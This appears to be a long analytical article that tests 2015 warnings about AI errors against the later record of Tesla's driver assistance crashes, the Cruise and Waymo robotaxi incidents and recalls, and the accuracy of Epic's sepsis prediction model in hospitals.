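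The 20 crashes do not prove that the recall failed. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, compared with fewer than five a month between mid-December and late April. The update may have helped, but the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update, and neither count accounts for miles driven. The Digital Trends chronology, which runs to October 2026, lists no outcome for the recall investigation.

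### Full Self-Driving and mistakes that leave no time

Most drivers in the frontal crashes had time to act but did not. FSD can also make a sudden mistake that leaves even an attentive driver little time. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars running FSD, which is installed in an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

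The incidents mostly involved cars driving through red lights or moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. Some cars apparently stopped correctly at a red light, which gave the driver good reason to think the system had detected it, and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Some changes into oncoming lanes seemed to give the driver little warning or chance to intervene, so NHTSA is asking whether a person can supervise such maneuvers.

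Many of these reports were complaints from owners, which the agency had not yet verified. By December 2025 it was investigating 62 complaints, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026). Tesla has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly informed drivers that the cars cannot drive themselves and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This argument addresses legal responsibility, but the warnings do not give drivers more time to react.

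In October 2024 the agency opened another investigation, into FSD crashes in glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It also installed software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation, which by then covered about 3.2 million cars, to a more advanced stage. In the nine crashes behind that decision, one of them fatal, the software either failed to recognize the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency also found that in each crash it examined, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

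Tesla began work on an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said that limits in its data had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so NHTSA suspects that Tesla did not report some of them.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla further questions. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they had to step in. NHTSA also asked for internal discussions of a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars under FSD, Autopilot and manual control. The public may never see those mileage figures, which would help in calculating crash rates that nobody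 outside Tesla has been able to work out. Nearly all of the 55 documents in the investigation's public file were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, from the trucking publication Land Line.

### Can the car tell when it needs the driver?

Tesla's poor-visibility warning is a simple version of the remedy that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed for handoffs, and the nine crashes show its weakness. When a car fails to detect a vehicle ahead, that failure does not itself trigger a warning. The system can warn the driver only if it detects the poor visibility independently, for example by measuring glare or fog. Tesla's system was supposed to do this but did not do it in time in these crashes. Bainbridge asked in 1983 who would notice when an alarm failed, and Tesla's design leaves that task to the driver.

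Since 2024 Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes. It can detect a driver who is looking away, whether or not there is danger ahead. This monitoring is meant to keep drivers ready at all times, rather than to predict when they will be needed. The vigilance research found that people could not sustain that constant readiness.

Reminders can still help. According to Teslarati, an IIHS study of drivers using Autopilot found that its safeguards could improve behavior immediately and over the longer term. Other changes in behavior looked like unintended side effects. The researchers thought their findings probably applied to other manufacturers' systems too.

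According to Tesla's manual, the camera cannot monitor the driver if it is covered, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep while the car traveled at about 60 miles per hour on a Canadian highway with two children inside. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. Digital Trends collected these incidents, which show that the monitoring can fail but not how often.

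Tesla has also sent mixed messages about how much attention it expects from drivers. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state.

### The Florida verdict and the latest crashes

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury could divide the blame, whereas the NTSB named a single cause after the Tempe crash, but it still placed most of the responsibility outside Tesla.

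Crashes like those that started the investigation in 2021 still happen. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of highway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends described the case, investigators had not confirmed that the system was running. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on federal records in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged. Redactions in those records make it hard for outsiders to establish what went wrong.

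### Verdict on Tesla

The harm that Dietterich and Horvitz warned of occurred, on a much larger scale than in Tempe, but their account of how handoffs fail explains only part of it. They expected people to take over suddenly and decide badly, whereas most drivers in the frontal crashes reacted very late or not at all. The 2015 texts also did not describe failures like the cancelled-steering crashes or FSD's sudden mistakes. The red-light violations are also relevant to the warning about software errors, although NHTSA has not established whether they resulted from programming errors or learned errors.

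No one yet knows how much harm these systems cause compared with a fair baseline. At least fourteen people died in frontal crashes over more than five years. The true number may be higher because Tesla does not learn of every crash, and a death rate can't be calculated without reliable mileage data. The best independent studies, which covered other makers' cars, found no convincing safety benefit from driver assistance, but they also don't support the claim that it makes driving more dangerous overall.

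Tesla has tried a limited form of the remedy proposed in 2015. Its software failed to warn drivers in time in the nine poor-visibility crashes, and camera monitoring still relies on drivers being able to stay alert while the car drives.

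## Driverless taxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo to November 2026

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody at the wheel to correct its software. It operates at Level 4, and only staff watching by video link can help it. Most of the American evidence concerns two companies, Cruise and Waymo. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and lost its California permits after one serious crash. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars appear to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but California barred them from freeways in November 2026.

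### The San Francisco crash of October 2023

The details come from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials about it. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

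On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. Cruise's prediction software, trained with deep learning, forecast that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was still in its lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

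Oncoming traffic blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi was tracking both and predicted that their paths would meet, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over the hood and roof and landed 21.5 feet in front of the robotaxi, in its lane. The robotaxi struck her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 miles per hour, having started to brake only a quarter of a second before.

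Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her, and that a human driver probably could not have. Koopman, using a later page of Exponent's report, argues that the car would have missed her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping-distance calculations support his argument. Braking at 0.9 g, roughly what police measured on the road in Tempe, a car traveling at 18.4 miles per hour stops in about 13 feet. That leaves the software and brakes about a third of a second to respond. People need around 1.5 seconds even for an obvious hazard, so a human driver at that speed would almost certainly have hit her too.

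The car then made a mistake that a human driver would not have made, registering a frontal impact as a side impact. Its collision software used the last tracked position of nearby objects to determine which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

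The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. The car stopped again only because her body held back one of the wheels, and software that monitors the car for malfunctions detected that the wheels were turning unevenly. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

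Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. Koopman calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning the parts worked as designed but the design did not cover the situation. This fits the 2015 concern about unforeseen situations better than the one about "programming errors". A trained model made the forecast that led the car to accelerate, but the dragging resulted from fixed rules acting on a wrong position and a wrong map.

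### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. They planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Reporters saw a shorter video that left out the dragging. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

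Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, since the reports were meant to help the company regain trust.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following week. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise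 had offered $75,000 to settle a state case that could have cost it $1.5 million. In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower rate than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's rate was significantly higher. The samples were small, at about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

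Waymo has since driven much farther. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring self-driving cars.

Comparing this record with human driving needs care because robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers don't report theirs. Researchers therefore count only crashes above some threshold, such as those that injured someone, and raise the human figure to allow for unreported cases. They also adjust for the type of road and vehicle. Kusano and colleagues published two such comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Another group compared insurance claims against Waymo with those against human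 drivers, matched by zip code.

| Comparison | Waymo miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections; fewer injuries in single-vehicle crashes too |
| Insurance claims, all human drivers | 25.3 million | 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury |
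| Insurance claims, drivers of the newest cars | 25.3 million | 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injury |

The last row compares Waymo's cars, which are new and well equipped, with similar cars driven by people. The gap hardly changed, which suggests that modern brakes and warning systems don't explain Waymo's advantage. The insurance results were statistically significant.

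Waymo was involved in all of these studies. Kusano and his co-authors work for the company, and its researchers wrote the insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Insurance claims measure liability, so they may omit crashes in which a robotaxi stops abruptly and is hit from behind.

Outside evidence is more limited but mostly agrees. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage figures from the companies. Its results are consistent with the 2025 comparison, since intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of the total if they fall more steeply than crashes in general. The method cannot measure how often the cars crash. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but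 that its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year because the company had put more cars on the road.

Waymo claims its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92 percent fewer that injure pedestrians. But Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should have to meet a higher standard than human drivers.

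A larger limitation is that the four comparisons, though good evidence about city streets, provide almost none about freeways. Waymo did not offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025, after the period all four cover.

### Whether deaths can be compared

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) noted that rare events take more miles to measure. Waymo then had 6.1 million miles of testing with a person at the wheel, enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which are far more common than severe ones.

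Deaths are rarer still, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record at 95 percent confidence is about 3/*n*. For 200 million miles, that is 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average, so even a record without a single death up to February 2026 could not have shown that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers.

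Waymo would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the national average. At its early 2026 pace, it would have driven that far by the middle of the year. A single death would raise the requirement to nearly 400 million miles. The national average is also a poor baseline because it includes fast rural roads that Waymo does not serve. For now, there is strong evidence of fewer injuries, but the claim of fewer deaths is a reasonable guess.

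### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars generally stopped, but some then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars to get out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and therefore drive past. Neither the priority-vehicle rule nor the new predictions were dangerous alone, and the rule had not caused this problem before the update.

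The first known case happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such incidents, and Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school bus hours, as the district had requested. At least five violations happened after Waymo told the district of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

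The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent its remote assistance staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five human drivers also passed the bus at the same stop.

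Human drivers also have a poor record of stopping for school buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass them, but the company included no figures in its filing. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each encountered.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quoted the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if the later violations were concentrated in the winter, or if police missed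 some. Either way, the November update had removed only one of the problem's causes.

### Closed lanes and the freeway ban

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when the service started. Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction work and police activity can look different on freeways. Both spoke to Baron, who reported the launch in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

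An early sign of trouble with road closures came in April 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled over in a coned-off area beside a freeway ramp. Other Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it in, and six robotaxis got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

In 2026, Waymo cars entered road closures at speed. In April, six drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May cases to software that had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs in May with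 police behind it, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and updated their software. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. The company tightened its restrictions on 6 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filings.

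The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and one that had tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. The DMV dated these incidents to 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that the agency stressed they happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the similar cases in May. Waymo then halted driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept operating on ordinary streets.

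On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall. None of the 11 incidents had caused a collision or injury.

The second recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car stopped when an officer signaled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying a stop command after losing sight of the person who gave it.

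This is the third case in which software lost information that a person would have kept. Uber's car in Tempe discarded its record of a pedestrian's earlier movements whenever it reclassified her, and Cruise's car lost track of a woman its sensors had followed for more than half a minute. Each company wrote its own software, so the weakness probably lies in how such systems represent things their sensors cannot currently see.

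On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit in San Antonio. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). As an interim remedy, the company restricted where and in what weather the cars could drive.

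### How a safer fleet can still fail in rare settings

These failures are consistent with the safety statistics. Suppose that human drivers and robotaxis each cover 100 million miles, of which 0.1 percent are in unusual settings such as construction zones. In this invented example, robotaxis crash one-fifth as often as human drivers on ordinary roads but five times as often in unusual settings.

| Setting | Miles | Human crashes | Robotaxi crashes |
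|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9 million | 300 (3 per million miles) | 60 (0.6 per million miles) |
| Unusual settings | 0.1 million | 1 (10 per million miles) | 5 (50 per million miles) |
| Total | 100 million | 301 | 65 |

The robotaxis have 78 percent fewer crashes overall, even though they are much more dangerous in construction zones. That advantage would shrink to 49 percent if unusual settings made up 2 percent of their miles, and it would disappear at just under 6 percent. A safety record from city streets may therefore not hold when a company adds freeways or cities with heavier rain.

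Crash statistics also leave out near misses. None of the known closed-lane or school bus incidents injured anyone, so they don't appear in the injury figures, but they did put road workers and children in danger. And because every car runs much the same software, a single flaw can affect cars in many places at once, whereas one human driver's carelessness does not make other drivers repeat the mistake. On the night of 18 May, several Waymo cars made the same mistake.

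### Cars that monitor themselves

Robotaxis have come closer than any other product to the self-monitoring that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed in 2015. Cruise's cars continuously checked their hardware and software and ranked any malfunction on a five-step scale. At the first step, the car finished its shift and went in for service. At the third, it pulled over, and at the fifth, when it had lost its main driving system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

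Engineers call such a stop a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that the name overstates the stop's safety, because the industry standard requires only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Whether it is safe to stop or pull over depends on what is around or under the car. In San Francisco, the maneuver caused much of the woman's injury, although it was designed to reduce risk.

Cruise's monitoring was built to detect broken parts. No part of the car was broken, but the software was wrong about where the woman was, and checks on its components could not reveal that error. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning unevenly, which was independent evidence of a problem, although the monitoring software did not identify the cause. As with Tesla's poor-visibility warnings, the monitoring needed a source of information that did not share the main system's mistake.

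Remote assistance is supposed to fill this gap. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them could "see and hear the bumps", but the car was already moving without anyone's approval. Koopman thinks a robotaxi that has hit something should stay put until a person has looked at the scene. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging.

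Robotaxis that stop and wait can block traffic, and Koopman suspects that complaints about this had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the street and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A stop that is safe for one car can be hazardous when dozens of cars stop together, especially if an ambulance needs to get through.

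The January case in Austin is more troubling for the 2015 proposal because the car stopped when in doubt and asked a person, as Dietterich and Horvitz had wanted. The agent, hundreds of miles away, gave the wrong answer. Remote staff face a version of the handoff problem because they must judge a scene they have only just started watching.

Having people monitor the whole fleet has worked better, though slowly. Waymo's engineers found the faulty interaction behind the school bus violations in October, after the first related citation, and by mid-November the company had updated thousands of cars without bringing them in. Carmakers could not do this when defects were mechanical. But this method only catches problems after failures happen, and the construction-zone incidents resumed within about three months of the June update.

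### The promise of saved lives

In 2015, supporters of self-driving cars expected them to save many lives by replacing drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The injury figures suggest that replacing human drivers does reduce injuries, at least on city streets, but it has happened more slowly than supporters expected.

At the national death rate, human drivers covering Waymo's first 200 million miles would have caused two or three deaths, so even a flawless fleet could have prevented no more than that by February 2026. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, about 16,000 times Waymo's total. Robotaxis will visibly reduce national road deaths only if there are far more of them and they keep their safety advantage on the faster roads where many of those deaths occur.

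Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Cruise's collapse suggests that openness matters. One of its cars seriously injured a woman after a human driver had hit her, and Koopman thinks Cruise's poor disclosure did more than the crash to shut the service down.

### Verdict on driverless taxis

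Software errors harmed people, most seriously in San Francisco. The cause of that harm, the construction zone errors and the case of the hidden police officer all match what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote about unforeseen situations. The school bus fault is closer to an ordinary programming error, because an update disrupted a rule that had worked before. However, Waymo did not disclose whether the new prediction method was a trained model.

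The warning about software errors looks much weaker for Waymo than for Cruise when their cars are compared with human drivers. The best available studies show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo's own researchers were involved in these studies, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Nobody has published a fair comparison for freeways or for driving around school buses.

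Driverless taxi companies seriously tried the remedy proposed in 2015, with mixed results. Self-monitoring can stop a car when its parts fail, but it has not reliably detected a working system's errors about what is happening on the road. Remote staff reached the Cruise car too late and gave the Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer.

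## Hospital software: the Epic sepsis model and doctors who work with AI

In their October 2015 article, Dietterich and Horvitz praised hospital systems that help physicians see which patients are at highest risk of complications. In the accompanying video, Dietterich cautioned that software making medical recommendations must be prepared for a patient with a new disease. Software that predicts sepsis has since provided evidence on both points.

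Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It causes a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Patients do better when treatment starts early, so a reliable warning could save many lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The evidence about its errors comes from researchers who compared its scores with what happened to patients. The errors did not lead to accident investigations like those after road crashes.

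### How a sepsis score works

Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each input *x* a weight *w* and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

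Training sets the weights so that *p* is high for past patients labeled as having sepsis and low for the others. Engineers choose the inputs and decide what counts as sepsis, but nobody writes a rule for identifying it from those inputs. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert. Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 4, and three patients without it have scores of 5, 3 and 2. At a threshold of 6, only the patient who scored 8 triggers an alert, so sensitivity is 50 percent and there are no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises sensitivity to 100 percent, but one of the three alerts is false.

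The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The five patients form six such pairs, and the sepsis patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

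### The Michigan test of 2021

The first large independent test of the model came three years after its release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

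Michigan had set its threshold at 6, within the range that Epic recommended. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67 percent, according to a summary by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent (the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert). The table applies these rates to 1,000 hospitalizations, 7 percent of them with sepsis.

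| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Most patients do not have sepsis, so even a false alarm rate of 17 percent produces far more false alarms than true ones. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a later commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023.

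Doctors recognized many sepsis cases without the software, so the 67 percent figure does not mean that two-thirds of patients with sepsis went untreated. The model added little to what doctors found themselves, because the patients whom it flagged and clinicians had missed made up 7 percent of all patients with sepsis.

Epic argued that hospitals must choose a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would change the numbers in the table but not the AUC. If the scores rank patients badly, a lower threshold finds more sepsis only by flagging many more patients who don't have it.

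The more substantial dispute was over how to define sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise about when sepsis began. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, since they measured success at different tasks, but the relevant task for nurses and doctors is predicting sepsis as clinically defined.

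### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A sepsis prediction is most useful before anyone has recognized the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They scored its predictions three times, each time excluding more of the later ones.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
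|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors also ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model was no better than chance. In 85 percent of the hospitalizations with sepsis, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had begun treatment. Researchers call this label leakage. A model that learns from doctors' orders can look accurate in old records while adding nothing to what doctors already think.

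Part of the drop occurs simply because early predictions have less data. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied on doctors' suspicions in addition to having less data early on.

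A spokesperson for Epic said other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in a randomized trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where patients received antibiotics sooner when the model's alerts reached doctors and pharmacists. Another evaluation, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no such improvement. An alert can speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, because it may prompt someone to act. The Michigan result undermines the claim that the model detects cases doctors don't yet suspect, but it does not prove that the alerts were useless everywhere.

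### When COVID-19 arrived

The kind of new disease Dietterich warned about reached American hospitals less than five years later. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after, daily alerts rose 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

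Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had left and the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have risen to 14 percent. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

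The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts do not show that the new disease made the model less accurate. Many of them may have been correct, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis caused by the virus in 28 percent of hospitalizations with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. Earlier research cited by Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well.

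The greater problem was what staff should do with the alerts. Hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which is treated mainly with antibiotics, and antibiotics do not work against a virus. The model gave each patient a single number without showing how uncertain it was or whether the patient resembled those in its training data, and it was the nurses who recognized that something had changed.

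Other developers have tried to build in that recognition. Shashikumar and colleagues (2021) designed a sepsis model called COMPOSER that gives no prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar, much like the anomaly detector Dietterich described in 2017. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego began using it. They compared periods before and after, so other improvements in care could explain some of the drop, and they did not isolate the effect of withholding uncertain predictions.

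### Epic's revised model

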